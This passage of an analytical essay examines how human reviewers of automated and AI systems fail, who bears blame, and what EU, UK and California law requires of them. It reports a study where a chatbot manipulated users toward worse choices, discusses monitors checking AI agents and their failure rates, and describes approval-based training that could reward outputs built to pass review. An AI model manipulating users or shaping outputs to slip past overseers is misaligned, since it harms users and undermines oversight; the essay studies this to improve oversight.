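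In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing bad enough to justify punitive damages, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

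If the verdict survives, it will show that an operator can be obviously careless without taking all the blame. The outcome differed from Tempe's partly because the Florida case was civil and the Tempe case was criminal. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, so no criminal court considered its guilt. The Florida jury also heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's design and marketing, which readers of a news story would not.

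### When agreeing is the safer choice

People who expect to be blamed may change how they review. Awad and colleagues mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores so that they will be less responsible if a defendant they release commits a crime.

Blame can take the place of paperwork in the earlier model of a reviewer's choice, where *q* is the probability she gives to the recommendation being wrong. If she expects blame *A* for accepting a wrong recommendation and *B* for overriding a right one, and cares about nothing else, she will override only if

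*q* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

If a reviewer is blamed equally for accepting a wrong output and for overriding a correct one, she minimizes her expected blame by overriding when she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a correct output brings three times as much blame, she has to be more than 75% sure the system is wrong before she overrides it. If it brings no blame, she would override any output she doubted at all.

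The car experiments give a rough idea of the two values. Estimates from the second study imply about 82 points of blame for a human supervisor who wrongly takes over from the car and kills someone, and about 68 for one who fails to correct the car's mistake. The threshold is then about 55%, so a supervisor influenced by these ratings alone would lean only slightly towards leaving the machine alone. That tendency could be much stronger in an office where a manager notices every override but hardly any approvals.

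In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked members of the public to act as jurors. They described a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice, after which the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, the mock jurors were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted its advice. They may simply have approved of standard care, because a doctor who rejected the advice gave the patient something unusual. But when the AI recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Standard care is normally a doctor's best defence, and the AI's contrary advice seems to have weakened it.

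Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed than if he had used no AI. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to accept every warning, including ones he thinks are false. If the AI had also missed the abnormality, jurors were no more likely to side with the patient than if the radiologist had used no AI, so he has less reason to keep looking when the AI finds nothing.

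Mock jurors read a short description and don't deliberate with others, and most harmed patients never sue. The experiments measure how the public judges doctors, but they don't test whether doctors defer to AI to avoid blame. If doctors do, deferring would be rational for them but would weaken oversight, because the hospital would be relying on them to catch the AI's mistakes when they have a personal reason to agree with it.

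### Is anyone responsible?

In some cases, nobody may deserve the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. A programmer doesn't write the rules that a learning machine eventually follows, and its operator can't foresee them. Matthias concluded that if such a machine causes harm and nobody was careless, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

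A gap of this kind would help to explain moral crumple zones, because people want someone to answer for a death and the operator is the nearest person to blame. But the two ideas differ, since a crumple zone can hide other people who are at fault, and in a gap nobody is.

The difficulty in Tempe was mostly that the people behind the failure were hidden. Someone decided that the software would discard Herzberg's movements, that it would wait a second before braking, and that one operator was enough. Investigators could find these decisions in the company's records. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a complex system that it becomes hard to see what each is responsible for, as with the programmers and executives behind the Therac-25.

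A true responsibility gap is more likely when a company has tested a machine carefully and it fails in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) considers self-driving cars that crash less often than the average driver, because cars that crashed more often would probably be unacceptable. An insurance fund could compensate their victims without finding a culprit, although this wouldn't satisfy someone who wants an explanation or an apology.

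Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers should prevent gaps by keeping systems under "meaningful human control". They set two conditions, whose names are easy to confuse:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

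Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and an approval button doesn't satisfy them if the person pressing it doesn't understand the system.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Its designers and operator had good reason to want it to stop for a person in the road, but it didn't respond to that reason when the person was away from a crosswalk. Tracing is harder to assess. Vasquez had three weeks of training and knew she was supposed to intervene, but it is unclear how well she understood the ways the software could fail. Some engineers must have understood its braking rules, but they may not have considered themselves responsible for what happened on the road.

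The two conditions are more useful for designing a system than for assigning blame after it fails. They don't specify how much understanding is enough, and one informed operator could satisfy the tracing condition even if managers had given her an unreasonable job. A company might then use "meaningful human control" to hold her responsible, which is what Elish warns about.

### Operators who deserve blame

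Some operators are careless, and a good theory would not always excuse them. The captain who silenced his cruise ship's alarms by raising the steering limit and then left the bridge had the knowledge, authority and time to act. McGee was also careless when he looked for his phone in a moving car.

Vasquez is a harder case. Authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records show she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. If she was watching the show, she chose to stop doing her job, which is worse than losing concentration, but if she was reading work messages, Uber's messaging may have contributed to her distraction. On either account, she repeatedly looked away from the road in a car she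 knew was experimental.

The objection refutes the claim that Vasquez was merely a victim of the system, but it doesn't refute Elish's argument. Blame isn't a fixed quantity, and her guilt doesn't settle how much Uber deserved. Uber had a camera pointing at its operators, so it could have found out that they were looking at their phones. A company that knows people will stop paying attention and still makes their attention its main safeguard is responsible for that choice, even when a particular operator behaves badly.

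A useful test is whether a more careful person in the same job would probably have prevented the harm. At Three Mile Island, a more careful operator would still have had a misleading instrument. In Tempe, a more careful operator would probably have seen Herzberg. But over thousands of hours of testing, some operator was likely to be looking away when the software failed.

Punishing Vasquez could do little about that. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept its record of an object's movement and could brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The company told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

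## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

A criminal court punished Vasquez for how she did her job, but other laws regulate the reviewer's job itself. Some require organisations to have a person oversee a machine, and others impose extra duties if no person is involved in a decision. Those duties can give organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little.

### Why a rule against "solely" automated decisions invites a token human

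The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one example.

An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, these include letting the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. It must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

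Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can argue that it doesn't apply if an employee makes the final decision. Adding that employee can cost very little, because one person who spends five seconds on each loan decision can approve 1,000 in under an hour and a half.

Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019), uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where a human acts as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. A researcher who uses the term told Canadian MPs about processes in which somebody looks at the machine's decision for three to five seconds (testimony published by openparliament.ca). He said organisations do this to avoid legal rules and human rights principles.

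It is hard to know how often that is the motive. An office may add a reviewer because its managers believe she will catch mistakes, and still give her five seconds per case. But if Article 22 is read literally, an office benefits equally whatever its motive. The article also does little about many of the most disputed public systems because, as Green points out, courts and child welfare agencies usually already had a person making the final decision.

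### Regulators and courts reject the token gesture

European data protection regulators say in joint guidance, quoted by the Spanish authority (AEPD) in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

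This is a sensible reading of the law, but it doesn't settle how to prove that a review was meaningful. According to Green, the joint guidance and British guidance from 2020 both warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, and an organisation could lower its rate by having staff overrule the machine at random in some cases, which would make its decisions worse.

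Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown how well qualified the employees were. An organisation that relies on its reviewers to avoid Article 22 may therefore have to produce evidence of their qualifications.

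In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how much the machine's output mattered. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

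The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would in practice lose their right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe them one and the bank generally didn't know how the score worked, so it could not give one. Calculating such a score is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies, even if the person affected never objects.

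A clerk's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't protect the company that calculated the score. The CJEU's test doesn't depend on whether the clerk was careless. Suppose she spends ten minutes reading each file and concludes, for good reasons, that the score is right 99% of the time. She isn't rubber-stamping, but the score may still be decisive, and the applicant needs an explanation from someone who knows how the company calculated it.

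The judgment leaves open how strong a score's influence must be, because the CJEU took the German court's finding about the banks as given. An auditor could measure the influence by withholding the score at random, but somebody would still have to choose a threshold. It is also less clear whether a court would treat a score as the decision when an agency calculates the score itself and its own staff make the final choice. The CJEU's argument about a gap in protection concerned an applicant, a bank and a separate scoring company, and an agency that calculates its own scores can't say that another company holds the explanation.

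### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, including many in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The rules divide responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The text below is the version in force after the July 2026 amendments, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

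Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The instructions must describe these measures and state the system's accuracy. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

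| What a reviewer needs | What the provider must make possible | What the deployer must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding the system's abilities and limits, and interpreting its output correctly | Competence and training |
| Power | Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and stopping the system safely | Authority |
| Resistance to automation bias | Remaining aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Nothing specific, though training could cover it |
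| Time | Nothing specific | Only "necessary support" |
| Motive | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

This covers much more than Article 22 does. A deployer breaks the law if it gives the job to someone who can't read the output or isn't allowed to disagree with it. The provision on knowledge would also make it hard for an office like Allegheny County's hotline to deliberately keep its staff from learning how a score works, although the staff might not need to know every weight in the formula.

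The provisions on time and motive are much weaker. An employer could train its reviewers well, authorise them to override anything, and then give each of them 400 files a day. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly stops an employer from making overrides more work than approvals. Extra work of this kind seems to have discouraged Polish job counsellors from changing profiles.

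Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, and its drafters clearly knew of the research on overreliance. But it only requires that reviewers can "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness is a weak remedy. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Article 14's general requirement of effective oversight may be more useful. If tests showed that trained reviewers missed nearly all of a system's serious errors, a regulator could argue that people can't effectively oversee it, even if their training covered bias. The provider might reply that the deployer had given the reviewers too little time. The regulator would then need to know how the reviewers perform under good conditions as well as under their usual workload.

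### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The system's logs must also record who verified the results.

The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%. But a false match is often a picture of someone who looks like the suspect, so the same pictures may fool both people. In the worst case, they make the same mistakes and the second check removes none of them. Requiring the checks to be separate should help, because the second person can't defer to the first, but both can still defer to the machine.

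EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border control or asylum work from the second check if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match.

### The postponed duties

These requirements don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

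On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which begin to explain which systems the rules will cover. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the guidelines' position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Arthur Cox, a law firm, explains that this is because adding a person doesn't change what the system is for or the area in which the deployer uses it.

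This removes most of the incentive that Article 22 created. A lender can't take its system out of the high-risk category by adding a token reviewer, and the reviewer of a high-risk system has to be competent. But the Act exempts some systems that don't pose a significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment, and a provider may claim that its tool does only that. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The official text of the Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) keeps the duty to document why a system qualifies for the exemption, and national authorities can ask to see that assessment.

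The draft guidelines give less help to a manager who accepts that her system is high-risk and wants to know how to oversee it. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers among the Commission's plans for 2026. An answer on workload or testing would probably appear in those guidelines.

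### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

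The Act also relaxes the old prohibition on solely automated decisions. Organisations can now make most such decisions if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Privacy advocates may reasonably see the change as a loss of protection, but it should also make fake reviewers less attractive, because a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a human made it.

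California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 on technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. The rules define human involvement more precisely than the British Act does. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the "authority to make or change the decision". If she meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the technology, and the business doesn't have to offer people the notices and opt-outs that would otherwise be required.

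| Rule | Test of human involvement | If the reviewer passes the test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | More than "a token gesture", according to regulators | Article 22 generally doesn't apply, unless an earlier score counts as the decision | Applies since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" | The rules on solely automated decisions don't apply | In effect since February 2026 |
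| California's privacy rules | Can interpret the output, analyses all relevant information, has "authority to make or change the decision" | The rules on automated decisions don't apply | In effect since January 2026, with compliance on automated decisions due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "Necessary competence, training and authority" | The other high-risk duties still apply | From December 2027 for stand-alone systems |

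California's definition is the most useful of these for an inspector, who can ask what the reviewer knew, what she opened and whether anyone had ever let her change a result. But it concerns how the reviewer works, while the CJEU's test in the SCHUFA case concerns how much the score affects the decision. If a clerk reads every file and follows the score 99% of the time, her employer would probably fall outside California's rules, but in the EU the score could still count as an automated decision.

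None of these tests sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A reviewer could meet California's definition in every case and still spot wrong outputs no better than chance. Lawmakers may have had good reasons to avoid a numerical standard, since many decisions have no agreed right answer and testing reviewers with easy planted errors could make bad oversight look good. But an organisation can therefore comply fully without knowing whether its oversight works.

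### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about criminal risk scores and Allegheny County's screening tool. He sorted them by what they ask of people:

- **Restricting solely automated decisions (20 documents).** These follow the pattern of Article 22, which countries including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa have adapted. Many also let people ask for human intervention afterwards.
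- **Emphasising human discretion (14 documents).** Canada's federal government, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when an automated system could have a high impact. All ten of the documents on risk tools are in this group.
- **Requiring meaningful human input (7 documents).** These recognise that a person's involvement can be superficial. They suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree, understand the algorithm, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

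Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade, and reviewers with real discretion often make decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. Little evidence supports the requirements for meaningful input either, because explanations often fail to help people catch errors and automation bias persists after training. Green adds that an algorithm can change how people weigh different considerations. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, apparently without realising it.

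The objection is right about the average reviewer in many studies, but not about every reviewer. Allegheny's staff and a minority of judges did better, apparently because they had relevant information that the machine lacked. A right to contest a decision can give reviewers such information, because the person affected may explain that a debt belonged to someone else or that a record is out of date. Green replies that this puts the burden on people after the harm has happened, and that many won't know they can appeal. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but appeals may still help the people who make them.

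Green's second objection is that a human oversight requirement makes flawed systems seem acceptable. His example is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that judges could use a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court knew of concerns about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required a written warning to accompany the scores. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

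Green finds this circular. If a score is never allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion hasn't removed the court's worries about the score's quality. This criticism is mostly persuasive. A judge could use a score to confirm a view she already held, but that is a poor reason to introduce a tool meant to improve decisions. Green argues that officials who don't trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

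The requirement can also shift blame onto the reviewer. After the Detroit arrest, the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such an unreliable system. The rule that a person must check each match made it easier for them to present a bad choice of technology as one detective's mistake.

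These cases show that officials use human oversight to defend flawed tools, but not how often the tools would have been abandoned without it. Without human oversight, Wisconsin's court might have banned COMPAS, or accepted the scores with another safeguard or none. Green's conclusion that governments should justify an algorithm before they adopt it doesn't depend on what would have happened, because an agency can be required to show that its tool works whether or not a person checks the output.

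### Does anyone enforce the stronger rules?

The best reply to Green is that lawmakers have learned from the weaknesses he found. His survey covers the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act but not the final law, which requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support. Adding a token human doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The provider must also meet separate standards for accuracy and data quality, so human oversight isn't supposed to make up for a bad system. This answers much of the second objection on paper, but it answers the first only if competent and well-supported reviewers actually catch errors. The Act relies on this but doesn't require anyone to measure it.

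The GDPR has been enforced, but slowly, at least in the leading case. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU didn't rule until December 2023. The German court then still had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. The Uber drivers also had to sue, and they first lost in the lower court. Both cases began with people who knew they had been harmed and suspected an automated system. A parent or job applicant who hears only that "a member of staff" made the decision has little reason to bring such a case.

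The AI Act doesn't depend on individual complaints to the same extent, because national authorities can demand documents and logs. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies. But no authority can enforce the high-risk oversight duties until they start in December 2027. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to provide the required human or how to enforce the requirement. McClune reasonably objects to the lack of a practical standard, but the complaint about enforcement is unfair given the Act's penalties and inspection powers.

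From 2 December 2027, public bodies and certain private companies must describe how they will carry out human oversight before they start using a high-risk system. The description is part of a required assessment of how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, and they must notify the authorities of the results. The European Commission published a draft form for the assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

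A completed form could reveal obviously nominal oversight, such as one reviewer for thousands of decisions a day. It is less likely to reveal that reviewers in an office with good procedures have stopped reading the files. An authority would have to inspect the office's logs to find that out, or ask the office to test its reviewers with known errors.

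## What makes human review work better?

If an office tested its reviewers with known errors and found that they missed most of them, it would need to change how they make each decision, how many decisions they face, or what they are rewarded for. Researchers have mostly tested the first kind of change, probably because those experiments are cheap to run with volunteers and a screen.

### Judging before seeing the advice

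A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may never form one of her own. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by making people think before they can accept an answer. Medicine and aviation already used the idea in checklists and diagnostic "time-outs", and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. The plain designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while the forcing designs made participants answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

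When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants using the plain designs followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI got the same meals right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

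Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57% against 56%). It seems to have helped participants catch more of the AI's errors but also led them to reject some of its good advice. By a rough calculation from these averages, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the plain designs and 67% with forcing when the AI was right. Forcing therefore helps an office only if a missed error does more harm than a rejected correct answer.

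Participants also liked the forcing designs less. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office that asks its staff which screen they prefer may pick a bad one. According to Communications of the ACM, forcing was most helpful to people who already tended to reason things through.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when it disagreed. They took no longer, so judging first may add little time. But the AI was more accurate than they were, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

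In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, participants who judged a case before seeing the AI's rating gave better first answers, but their final answers were not detectably better. Participants read witness statements and rated a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. When the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right before seeing it and 43% were right afterwards. Of those who saw the wrong rating first, 34% were right, but the gap between the two groups' final answers could be due to chance. In a larger second experiment, there was almost no gap. Few participants adopted the AI's answer, and most of those who ended up wrong chose "medium". In the heart-sound trial, participants who judged first also gave up correct answers.

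*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions a trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation may also entrench a reviewer's own mistakes. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendation more when it matched their own judgement.

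Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is still useful because it creates a record of their initial judgment. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that a third party should settle disagreements. This would stop reviewers from quietly dropping a correct answer, though it adds the expense of a third party.

Cognitive forcing may also work better on an agent's plan than on a yes-or-no answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts for people reviewing AI-written plans and found that questioning a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most.

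### Uncertainty on the screen, and reasons for agreeing

In the meal experiment, participants did no better with a line giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure than with the plain explanation, even though such a line should help a reviewer who can't tell which recommendations deserve a closer look. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, also lists showing uncertainty as having no effect.

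One explanation is that a percentage doesn't make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people check when it seems worth the effort. On that view, "70% confident" should help less than a link to the payslip that contradicts the recommendation. A confidence figure also doesn't protect against errors the machine makes with high confidence. It may be more useful to a manager deciding which files people should read.

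Requiring reasons for agreement addresses a different problem, the extra work of an override. In the earlier model, a reviewer overrides when her probability *q* that the recommendation is wrong is high enough. If an approval now costs her effort *k*ₐ and an override costs *k*ₒ, she will override when

*q* > 1/2 + (*k*ₒ − *k*ₐ)/(2*L*),

where *L* is how much she minds a wrong decision. Equal paperwork brings the threshold back to one half. It also takes time, since a one-minute reason for each of 2,000 approvals adds up to 33 hours.

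Those 33 hours might produce very little thought. In the coin-flip trial, analysts justified their choices with the agent's own arguments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested more directly whether requiring a written reply helps. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example towards a worse hotel. Without any protection, participants followed its steering 71.7% of the time. When a separate program warned them at the moment of manipulation, this fell to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no protection, though with only 30 people in each group they could have missed a moderate one.

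An office can also make approvals and overrides take equal effort by dropping the override form and asking for reasons on a random sample of both. Auditors would have less to read, but reviewers would no longer save effort by agreeing with the system.

### Fewer decisions

If approval fatigue comes from too many requests, the obvious remedy is to make fewer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, so the reviewer can see how they fit. By then, any harm the agent did along the way has already happened, so the method suits drafts and test copies better than live systems. Claude Code users readily reject plans, which suggests that people engage with larger decisions, but nobody knows how many bad plans they catch.

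Another way to cut the number of decisions people review is to send them only those with the highest stakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which is thorough but means the AI saves no work. Some later proposed looking for the cases that mattered most, such as those where the AI had failed a student by giving too few points.

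Routing also helps people catch errors if the files they are sent have a higher error rate than the rest, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. But nobody reads the remaining files, and Allegheny's special procedure for high scores has the same gap. An office that routes by stakes therefore also needs to read a random sample of the files it would otherwise leave unread.

### Does a machine that checks a machine remove the problem?

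Automated checks can take over routine approvals. In Anthropic's trial, the automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than people did, which is a strong reason to use automated checks for that kind of error.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reviewer adds safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. Suppose a benefits system makes 100 errors, and a checking program catches 90% of errors in testing. If 40 of those errors come from wrong entries in tax records that both programs rely on, the checker can be expected to catch only 90% of the other 60, or 54. A clerk who reads the same records will also miss those 40, but one who phones the applicants might catch them.

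Someone also has to decide what the checker should block and notice when it gets worse. The program that detected manipulation in *AI Watchdog* agreed with the researchers' script 92% of the time when they selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment. Its warnings changed what people did, but people didn't report being more aware of manipulation. As the paper points out, a company with bad incentives could use the same method to steer people, so the monitor needs independent auditing.

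Someone still has to check the checker, but that is easier than reviewing every permission prompt. A small team can test the checker on hundreds of known errors, with plenty of time and the right answers in front of it, while a person facing her fiftieth prompt has neither. This advantage disappears if the office skips those tests and asks a clerk to catch whatever the checker lets through, because the remaining errors will be rarer and probably stranger.

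### Time, practice and feedback

Protected time means limiting how many files a reviewer handles and providing breaks and changes of task. It addresses haste and fatigue, and its main cost is wages. The evidence is indirect. The experiment with a 30-second timer and the Montreal colonoscopy study suggest that haste and long sessions do harm, but neither tested whether a lighter workload helps caseworkers catch more errors.

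MIT News reports an MIT Media Lab study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts for a month became worse at detecting misinformation without it. Regular work without AI may not be enough to prevent this loss of skill. The Polish endoscopists did some, and their unaided detection still fell, possibly because a doctor who misses a growth seldom finds out. Practice on closed cases with known answers would provide that feedback without exposing applicants to trainees' mistakes.

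Seeded errors can give reviewers feedback during ordinary work. Airport security has long used a version of this. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. She gets feedback immediately and sees targets more often. If 1% of an office's files contain an error, adding about four files with planted errors to every 100 raises the share to 5% and adds about 4% to the work.

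Airport practice is only a model for this, because a weapon has a recognisable shape and an unfair refusal may not. Reviewers could learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. They might also reject more files, so the office has to track false alarms too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. If managers use the results to punish staff, staff will have good reason to concentrate on spotting the planted errors.

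Training without this kind of feedback has a weaker record, since warnings didn't protect Skitka's students. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, found that a sample from the United States Military Academy was less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, and argues that militaries can lower the risk through training. But the academy also selects its students, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of selection.

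Finally, a reviewer needs to be able to stop the system without being penalized for it. Her manager could drop output targets and treat a mistaken stop made in good faith as part of the job. In the earlier model of blame, a smaller penalty for a wrong override means she needs less confidence before she acts. She would also make more unnecessary stops, which would keep applicants waiting. The experiment with small payments and immediate feedback suggests that incentives matter, but its participants had no manager who could punish them.

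### Proposals for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these remedies in a position paper on AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because a person who mostly approves an agent's work loses the attention and skill that approval requires. This claim is stronger than the studies of deskilling support, since the colonoscopy results conflict.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, and a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. Training could therefore reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve. This is plausible, and it would make poor review harmful beyond the case being reviewed, but the paper doesn't measure it.

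The proposals fall into six groups. The paper doesn't test any of them, so the evidence below comes from other work.

| Group | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
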